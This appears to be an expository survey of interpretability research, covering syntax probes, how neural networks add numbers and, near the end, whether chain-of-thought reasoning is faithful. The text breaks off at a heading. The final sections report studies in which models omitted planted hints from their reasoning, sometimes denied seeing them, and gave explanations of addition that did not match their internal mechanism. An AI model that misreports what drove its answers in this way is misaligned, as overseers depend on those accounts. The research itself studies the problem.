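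### Distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for trees in the geometry of activations. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In the example, "dogs" is one step from "chase", two from "cats" and three from "old". Two words are linked exactly when they are one step apart, so the distances determine the links. If the distances between a model's vectors matched those in the tree, an observer could draw the tree from the vectors alone.

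The vectors also hold a great deal besides syntax, so the distances between whole vectors won't match. The probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix B, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another by weighting and adding its entries. If h_i and h_j are the vectors of words i and j, the probe looks for a single B that makes this true for all pairs of words in all sentences:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of steps between word i and word j

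The left side is a squared length, the sum of the squares of a vector's entries. Here are some invented vectors for the example:

| Word | Vector in the model | After multiplying by B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 7) | (1, 0, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| old | (0, 1, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 1) |
| cats | (0, 1, 0, 7) | (0, 1, 0) |

The fourth entry represents something about meaning, and this B drops it. Before B is applied, the squared distance from "dogs" to "chase" is 1 + 25 = 26, but from "dogs" to "cats" it is only 2, because both are animals. Afterwards, "dogs" is at squared distance 1 from "chase", 2 from "cats" and 3 from "old", as in the tree, and the other three pairs also match. Squaring works because each link is a step perpendicular to the others, so the squares of the steps add up, by Pythagoras' theorem.

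Nobody knows the right B for a real model in advance, so Hewitt and Manning fitted it using newspaper sentences with known trees. They adjusted B to shrink the average gap between the two sides of the formula and left the language model unchanged. For each new sentence, they drew the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance and counted how many of its links were correct. A second probe matched squared length to a word's depth in the tree, which identifies the word at the top.

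They tested ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Both were leading models at the time, and neither had been trained on syntax trees.

| Vectors | Correct links | Correct top word |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| No model: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7% | 54.3% |
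| ELMo's word vectors plus a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The random layer is the most useful comparison because it has the same capacity as ELMo's trained layer. It gets 60 per cent of the links right, so only the gap above that is due to what the trained layer learned, and that gap is still large. The information is also compact. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further improvement.

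Hewitt and Manning took their results as evidence that the vectors embed entire syntax trees. This slightly overstates the results, because a twenty-word sentence has nineteen links, and at 82.5 per cent accuracy about three of them are wrong.

### What the probe learns by itself

According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned syntax. Because researchers train the probe on correct answers, some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model.

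In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. One of their probes predicts each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing among 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition and "ran" as a numeral. No language model can have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

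A linear probe, which only weights and adds entries, got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real labels right but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. For links between words, the control task randomly assigned each word to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real links and 93.0 per cent on the random ones.

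The control task can also change how layers compare. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent. But the gap between accuracy on parts of speech and accuracy on random labels was larger in the second layer, 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because each word's identity is easier to extract there.

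A probe that scores highly on random labels can memorise, but it may still have used real syntactic information when that was available. So control tasks give a reason to prefer simple probes, such as Hewitt and Manning's, more than they refute any particular result. They also do not show whether the model itself uses the information.

### Better trees, better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, we might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, from BERT's relatives and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They trained the structural probe and two variants on each model, and measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made up of 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence,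 and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

The accuracy of the trees did not predict the test scores. Only one of thirteen groups of grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, showed a significant relation, and even that may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues had also trained a probe to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax, and its accuracy predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

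They then looked at single links. When a model chooses between "is" and "are", the link from the verb to its subject should matter most. But in three of four difficult sets, most models got the pair right when the probe missed the relevant link, or wrong when the probe found it, in 40 to 60 per cent of cases. This is close to the rate expected if the probe's success and the model's success were unrelated.

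The comparison between models is weak evidence against trees, since the models' overall scores are fairly close and any relation would be hard to detect. The comparison of single links doesn't have this problem. It suggests that these models at least don't use the trees that probes produce when they choose a verb. A model might still store the same links in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

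### Moving a verb into a clause

To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where BERT has to fill the gap. The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and must agree with "skater", so the answer is "is". A verb inside the clause would agree with "officers". If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, then changing the gap's vector to encode that the gap is inside the clause should make "are" more likely.

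They first had to find where BERT encodes whether a word is inside a relative clause. They trained a linear classifier to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside, which gave one direction in the activations. They removed the information along that direction, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this until they had eight directions. Their training sentences prevented the classifiers from simply memorising words. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to pick up information about whether verbs were singular or plural.

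The intervention changes only the part of the vector that lies along these directions. If the gap's vector had the value −0.5 along one of them, where negative means outside, Ravfogel and colleagues would flip the sign and multiply by four, giving +2, to encode "inside". To encode "outside" more strongly, they would keep the sign and multiply by four, giving −2. They did this at one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are".

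Every layer of the BERT models contained information about clause boundaries, but changing that information affected the verb as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. Someone who relied on probes alone would have concluded that the other layers also play a role in agreement, which the interventions did not confirm. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also influenced agreement in sentences with other types, which suggests that the model has a fairly general category of relative clause.

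So BERT contains syntactic structure that affects its predictions, but this experiment found much less than a tree. It found a yes-or-no feature for whether a word is inside a relative clause, which is like a bracket counter that can only reach 1. Ravfogel and colleagues assumed that no relative clause contains another, and suggested that a number for the depth could cover nested clauses. That number would be a full bracket counter, but it still wouldn't be a tree.

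Other interventions support the same conclusion, though not all of them work reliably. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues, in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations impaired its verb agreement. They also cite circuits, small parts of a network that researchers have identified as the mechanism of one behaviour. One handles agreement, and another connects a word like "what" with its place later in the sentence, as in "what did the chef buy". However, Agarwal and colleagues cite 2021 work by Tucker and colleagues, in which interventions guided by probes had predictable effects with some models and probes but not others. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can become sensitive to hierarchical structure. The evidence supports that conclusion well, but a system can be sensitive to a hierarchy without storing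 all of it.

### Languages with a known grammar

Research on English has the further difficulty that nobody knows the true tree. Linguists disagree, for instance, about which word is the head of a phrase such as "to the store", and a probe trained on one convention may mark a model down for following another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing languages. Each has a grammar that rewrites placeholders level by level until only the symbols 1, 2 and 3 are left. These are three of the rules of one such grammar:

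- 8 → 1 2
- 8 → 3 3 1
- 9 → 3 3

In a string containing 3 3 1 2, the first three symbols could come from the placeholder 8, or the first two could come from the placeholder 9 and the last two from an 8. Only the rest of the string can determine which parse is correct, and strings can be up to 729 symbols long. Brackets are easier because the two symbols in `()` always belong together. The textbook method for these harder languages is dynamic programming, which works out which placeholders could have produced each short stretch of the string, stores the answers, and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones until it has covered the whole string.

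Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on such strings, without showing them the rules. In the hardest language, only about one random string in 10^60 is valid, yet the models completed strings correctly most of the time. A linear probe could recover almost perfectly which placeholders each symbol had come from. Symbols attended to the ends of the nearest completed stretches, sometimes hundreds of symbols back, which are the positions dynamic programming would use to combine those stretches. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the models do something like dynamic programming.

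The result for the placeholders is stronger than any result for English, because it can be checked against a correct answer. The suggestion about the method is less secure. The paper also tests a variant without learned attention, in which each position receives fixed averages of the positions before it. On the hardest grammar, this variant matched the true probabilities more closely than the original GPT-2 design did, with a divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046. So a model can produce output of this quality without attention that picks out the ends of stretches, though the original models may still use it.

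It is also unclear how much of this carries over to English. Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars with neatly separated levels to get clean results, and they don't claim that the results hold for all grammars. They also tried a grammar derived from English newspaper sentences, which was so much easier that models with about 100,000 parameters learned it well. Its sentences average 28 words, and how words group is usually clear from their neighbours. Learning to predict the next symbol can lead a network to encode nearly the whole tree when prediction requires it, but predicting English may require less. The difference in difficulty might also explain why BERT-type models did not encode the trees of the invented grammars, although Hewitt and Manning had found rough English trees in BERT.

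Two papers from 2026 continue the work on invented grammars. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* makes its argument about grammars in which every symbol is equally deep in the tree, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* concerns the inside-outside algorithm, which uses dynamic programming to calculate how probable each placeholder is for each stretch of a string.

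### Categories without a grammar

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that we don't have to choose between symbols and vectors. Language is partly regular and partly messy. "A student are crossing the street" is wrong, but "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are", depending on whether the speaker has the group or its members in mind. Neural networks can handle both kinds of case because many of their units respond gradually to moderate inputs and almost like a switch to extreme ones. Boleda thinks language models use this flexibility and develop nearly discrete categories for grammar alongside continuous representations of features such as word meaning.

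Boleda counts a mechanism as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in a single linguistic construction. For example, in a translation system that Bau and colleagues studied in 2019, changing one neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" into the masculine "los partidos interesados". The article, noun and adjective all changed together, and the result was still correct Spanish, although it now referred to political parties. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in 2024 that a single circuit in the model Gemma 2B handles verb agreement in both English and Spanish.

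These parts are not symbols in the traditional sense. When researchers disabled some of the components in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, other components performed their function instead. In a study of a small GPT-2 model, about 90 per cent of the attention heads responded to several unrelated properties. Boleda acknowledges both points and concedes that the definition of "near-symbolic" is fuzzy.

Another reason for caution is that a discrete mechanism need not be a grammatical one. The GPT-2 circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and producing the one that is left. These steps form a clear, discrete algorithm, but not the one linguists use to explain indirect objects, and it would work just as well on a list of names. Boleda provides good evidence for categories inside language models,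 but the evidence for a grammar that combines them into trees is much weaker.

Coopmans and Martin, in *Diverging views on the role of structured representations*, doubt that predicting words will reliably produce such a grammar. Their main example is about who a pronoun can refer to:

- When he finished his essay, the boy was happy.
- He was happy when the boy finished his essay.

In the first sentence "he" can refer to the boy, but in the second it can't. The difference comes from the tree, since the pronoun comes before the noun in both sentences. A noun like "the boy" cannot refer to the same person as "he" if it lies anywhere below the first branching point above "he". In the second sentence that point is the top of the whole sentence, so "the boy" lies below it. In the first it is the top of the clause that starts with "when", and "the boy" is outside that clause.

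Both sentences are grammatical, but the second lacks a meaning that the first has. Coopmans and Martin argue that training a model to predict words may do little to teach it the principle behind this difference. The principle might not improve the model's predictions at all, or a cruder regularity such as word order might work nearly as well. In November 2024 they asked GPT-4o about the second sentence. It first said that "he" was someone else, but then said that "he" could be the boy if the context made that clear. Children of about three already reject that reading.

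One conversation with one model is weak evidence, and it tested whether the model could state what the sentence allows, not whether it follows the principle when it reads or writes. The argument also underestimates what a model can learn from text. A story that contains the second sentence will normally go on to treat "he" and the boy as two people, so a model that distinguishes them will predict the rest of the story better. But Coopmans and Martin are right that good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned this principle rather than a set of regularities that usually agree with it.

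They also appeal to impossible languages, which have rules that depend on counting or reversing words and which children don't acquire naturally. In 2020 Mitchell and Bowers trained a recurrent network on English in which the words after a special marker appeared in reverse order. The network learned verb agreement equally well in this language and in normal English, and used many of the same weights for both. People can learn such rules too, but apparently not in the same way they learn natural ones. In a 2003 brain imaging study, activity in a region that includes Broca's area increased as people got better at natural rules and decreased as they got better at unnatural ones.

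Kallini and colleagues seemed to find the opposite for transformers in 2024, when a GPT-2 model learned ordinary English faster than several scrambled versions. Coopmans and Martin reply, fairly, that each scrambled version contained all the rules of English plus an extra one. They propose a language in which the agreement marker comes a fixed number of words after the subject noun, so that counting replaces a rule of English.

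Even a clear result on that test would mainly show how closely models resemble people. A network could use the same general machinery for natural and unnatural rules and still build trees for the natural ones. And as Coopmans and Martin point out, if a model handled some construction without a tree, that would not mean people do too.

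## How networks add numbers

Addition has a known textbook procedure, whereas nobody knows the true tree of an English sentence. The procedure adds each column of digits from right to left, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. For 36 + 59, the ones make 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and the tens make 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A network that worked this way would have internal states that researchers can look for, namely a total for each column and a carry of 0 or 1. Changing the carry would change the next digit by one.

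### Angles instead of digits

The clearest result comes from a very small network trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as a separate symbol without digits and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on pairs it had never seen, so by then it must have had some general method. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

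The network turns the two numbers into angles and adds those, instead of adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. On a clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. No step subtracts 12, because a full turn leads back to the start.

The network's vectors contain the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself. On a clock face, the cosine is how far the number lies above the centre, and the sine is how far it lies to the right. To get from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

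cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 8 and 7, the first line gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The result is level with the centre and fully to the right, at 3 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct. On the clock, the scores for 8 + 7 would be:

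| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 12 or 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

With 113 numbers around one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five circles, on which adding one means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places. If the circles count equally, the right answer gets 5 points and the answer that is one too high gets about −2, because on most of the circles it is far from the right one.

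Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that waves of this form explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The network did clearly worse when they removed any one of the five circles from the scores, and better when they kept only those five. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

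This is a real isomorphism. Each number has its own position on a circle, and adding two numbers corresponds to making one turn after another. But correct answers alone could not have revealed this structure, because a network that added the numbers normally and subtracted 113 whenever the sum reached 113 or more would give the same answers. The structure also matches addition rather than the steps a person would use to add.

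### The clock and the pizza

Networks that put numbers on circles can still add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. One network with ordinary attention used the method just described, which the researchers call the clock. In another, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. This network also put the numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two being added.

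On a clock face, 8 and 7 add up to 3, and the point halfway between them is in the direction the hour hand points at half past seven. The pair 10 and 5 also adds up to 3, and its midpoint is in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 12 and 3 is on the opposite side, towards half past one. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza.

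Unlike the clock method, the pizza method favours the right answer less clearly the closer the two numbers are to being opposite each other on the circle. Opposite numbers always have the centre as their midpoint, so 1 and 7, which add up to 8, have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, which add up to 10. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by the absolute value of cos((a − b)/2), which shrinks to zero for opposites.

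This difference shows up in the scores. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Using several circles helps with pairs of numbers that one circle handles poorly, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be so on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

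Both networks learned the task, so their answers would be nearly the same, but their output scores differ enough to tell them apart. Whether two systems are output-equivalent therefore depends on how much of the output an observer records. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength switched it from one method to the other, and some networks used neither.

How different the two methods are depends on how abstractly we describe them. Both put the numbers on several circles and choose the answer on which the circles agree. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a single algorithm at an abstract level. That could be right even though one network multiplies coordinates and the other averages them. The waves themselves are well supported. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports an almost perfect match between the predicted waves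 and the neuron inputs in another small model.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models receive a number such as 226 in one piece rather than as three digits, so they would have to recover the digits before using the textbook procedure.

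Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic by giving it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replacing one part's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted the part as important if this made the right answer much less likely or the other problem's answer much more likely. The important parts together formed a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers.

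Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others are active when, for instance, the first number is even. Many slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. In an invented example, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another does so for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers from 140 to 165. All three raise the score of only one answer, 158, which is the right answer to 226 − 68. The neurons don't need to act in any particular order.

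Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several patterns support each answer. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

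The evidence against a table is strong, because the same neurons help with many different problems. Whether the models lack an algorithm depends partly on the definition of "algorithm", since many small rules whose effects add up are also a procedure. Nikankin and colleagues chose the patterns themselves by looking at what the neurons responded to, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. A more orderly description of the same neurons might exist.

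The heuristics work across different ways of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums in symbols, computer code and word problems, using Llama-3-8B and two smaller models. The models used a shared circuit for all three forms. Disabling it impaired their arithmetic, and the circuit alone was enough to do the calculation.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more orderly description of how language models add. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

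In all three models, the vectors for numbers resemble positions on a spiral staircase, or helix. Larger numbers are higher up, and numbers with the same last digit are directly above one another. This takes one entry for the height and two for the position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers. The full description adds circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers, which makes nine entries in total. If a model adds angles as the small network does, two of the circles would handle 36 + 59 like this:

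| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

In principle, the second circle gives the whole answer. But its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so with a little noise it can only narrow the answer to about 95, and the first circle is needed to fix the last digit. Nothing is carried, because each circle uses the whole number rather than a single column.

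To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted a vector for the right one. The original vector raised the right answer's score by 8.34 points. A vector rebuilt from just the nine entries of the helix raised it by 7.21, 86 per cent as much. One rebuilt from powers of the number instead of circles raised it by 3.09.

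They then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention copies the helices of the two numbers to the last position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values.

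Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but this goes further than their evidence. They did not find the operation that combines two helices into one, and only suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities. The pizza networks also had circles, so finding circles before and after a calculation does not show which calculation took place. They acknowledge the gap and allow that the clock may be one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the best at adding.

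The helix and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. If a neuron is active for every sum ending in 5, its activity is a wave that repeats every ten numbers. A neuron that is active for sums between 150 and 180 has one broad peak, which a slow wave can approximate. The waves would then explain why these heuristics occur, but they probably don't explain every heuristic, since some parts of a model respond to answers with particular first digits, which don't recur at regular intervals.

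### Two routes to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They first trained a substitute network to imitate the model's layers using units called features, which are easier to interpret. They could then map which features influence which others on a single problem, and test parts of the map by changing features in the real model.

The map for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One runs from features for numbers of roughly the right size to a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", then to a feature for a sum of about 92. The other runs from a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

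The second route resembles part of the textbook procedure, because Claude has memorised what 6 and 9 make, much as schoolchildren do. But a child who writes down the 5 must also carry a 1 to get the tens column right. Claude needs no carry here because its estimate of the sum's size already includes the ones. As long as that estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit determines the exact answer.

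The researchers found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude predicts the year 1995. Since the first volume appeared in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to add, because the intervention changed only the last digit of the year, from 5 to 8, and 9 + 9 ends in 8.

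The whole account is less certain than this step. The substitute network imitates the model imperfectly, with a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent even at 30 million features. The map also covers only one problem at a time, so it has no figure like the 96 per cent for Llama3-8B's circuit. However, when the researchers looked at features across all 10,000 sums of numbers up to 99, they again found many partial results side by side and almost no feature for a complete answer before the last layers.

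They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The map for this longer conversation showed that the same features had produced 95. The researchers' explanation is that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right numbers. Its explanation of addition therefore need not match how it adds.

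Claude's explanation describes the textbook procedure, but it is no better evidence that Claude used that procedure than the number 95 is. Both are output, and a system can produce the explanation without carrying anything. One exchange does not show how often such explanations are wrong. The situation is different when a model writes out a longer sum column by column before it answers, because it can use the earlier steps to produce the later ones.

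Claude may still be adding even though it doesn't carry. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can have a principled kind of understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them, as the small network did. They also expect cruder mechanisms to remain active alongside such circuits. On this view, the mechanism has to capture how sums depend on the numbers, and the textbook's column method is only one way to do that.

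### Months, digits and newer models

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to work out that six months after August is February. This is an even clearer example of output whose structure differs from the mechanism behind it, because questions about months follow addition modulo 12. A circle with twelve positions would be a natural guess for the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark cite earlier work in which the days of the week did lie on a circle inside language models.

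According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, but not every 7, 12 or 24. To add six months to August, the model would first get something like 14, then have to convert it to February. Addition modulo 12 correctly describes the month answers, but the part of the model that adds does not work modulo 12.

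However, Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. So a mechanism found for one kind of sum might not be the one a model uses for another.

Some networks do handle digits separately, as the textbook method does. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez in which small transformers split longer sums into a separate stream for each digit and use different methods for different positions. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds in language models, even though some of these models receive three-digit numbers in one piece. It also cites evidence that wave-like representations of numbers appear in several model families, and that a model's accuracy depends on how clean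 the waves are.

Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusion might not hold for models that receive one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. Because the model writes the leftmost digit first, it must compute the carries from the columns further right before writing their digits. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

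Simple probes on the last layer recovered the final digit of a column's total in 98.6 per cent of cases, and the carry into the column in 96.8 per cent. The textbook procedure uses the same quantities, but the carry here does not behave like a whole number passed from one column to the next. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. Rounding this down gives the true carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 with some error and then rounds the estimate down.

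This predicts where mistakes should occur. If the contribution from the right is 1.51, a small error makes no difference. If it is 0.98, a slightly high estimate turns a carry of 0 into a carry of 1, making the digit one too large. The model's mistakes were mostly off by one and were concentrated where the contribution was close to a whole number. A curve based on a typical error of 0.05 explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

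Wen and colleagues also intervened on the model by pushing activations along the direction from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2, in cases where this should change the digit from 4 to 5. The digit changed, and borderline cases needed a smaller push than clear ones. This supports the idea that the model uses a continuous carry, but they tested only one column total at one position in the number. They also worked mainly with the last layer, so they have not shown how the model calculates the estimate.

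The older conclusion still holds after these newer results, with a correction. Language models have definite internal structure for addition, and changing it changes their answers in predictable ways. In a model that reads single digits, this structure includes column totals and a kind of carry, so it is closer to the textbook method than the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are. It is still a different procedure, because the model makes more mistakes when the other columns add up to almost enough for another carry, and a person who carries correctly has no reason to do that. All of these models are small or date from 2024, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may add differently.

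## Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Current language models usually write out steps before they answer a hard question. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, and then answer 408. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. It looks like an account of how the model got its answer, so readers easily infer that each written step corresponds to a step the model computed, and that the answer came from those steps.

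Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when it had added in another way, but it wrote that explanation after the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer become part of its input, so it can build on them. These steps may therefore be causally used, meaning that changing them would change the answer. They can still be wrong about what the answer depends on. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes this correctly.

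### Hints that change the answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced its answer. They can arrange this by planting a hint in the question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues did this. Hints such as an expert's supposed opinion shifted the models' answers, but the models left the hints out of their explanations.

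In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that reasoning models have sometimes written that they saw no hint when one had changed their answer.

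Young repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights are public. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then got the same questions with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to exactly that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged this. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of text, with B as the hinted option:

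| Hint | Switches | Chain of thought acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor thinks it is B | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists B as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed B | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models seem more likely to comment on a hint that looks improper than on one that only applies social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints in 94.6 per cent of cases and helpful ones in fewer than 2 per cent.

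The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of Young's cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second method of judging the same texts, which started with a search for key phrases, raised the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Some of the switches may also be coincidences, since any change to a question's wording can change the answer. So no single number measures how faithful a model is, but the omissions are too common, across too many models, to treat a chain of thought as a complete list of what produced the answer.

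### Leaving something out

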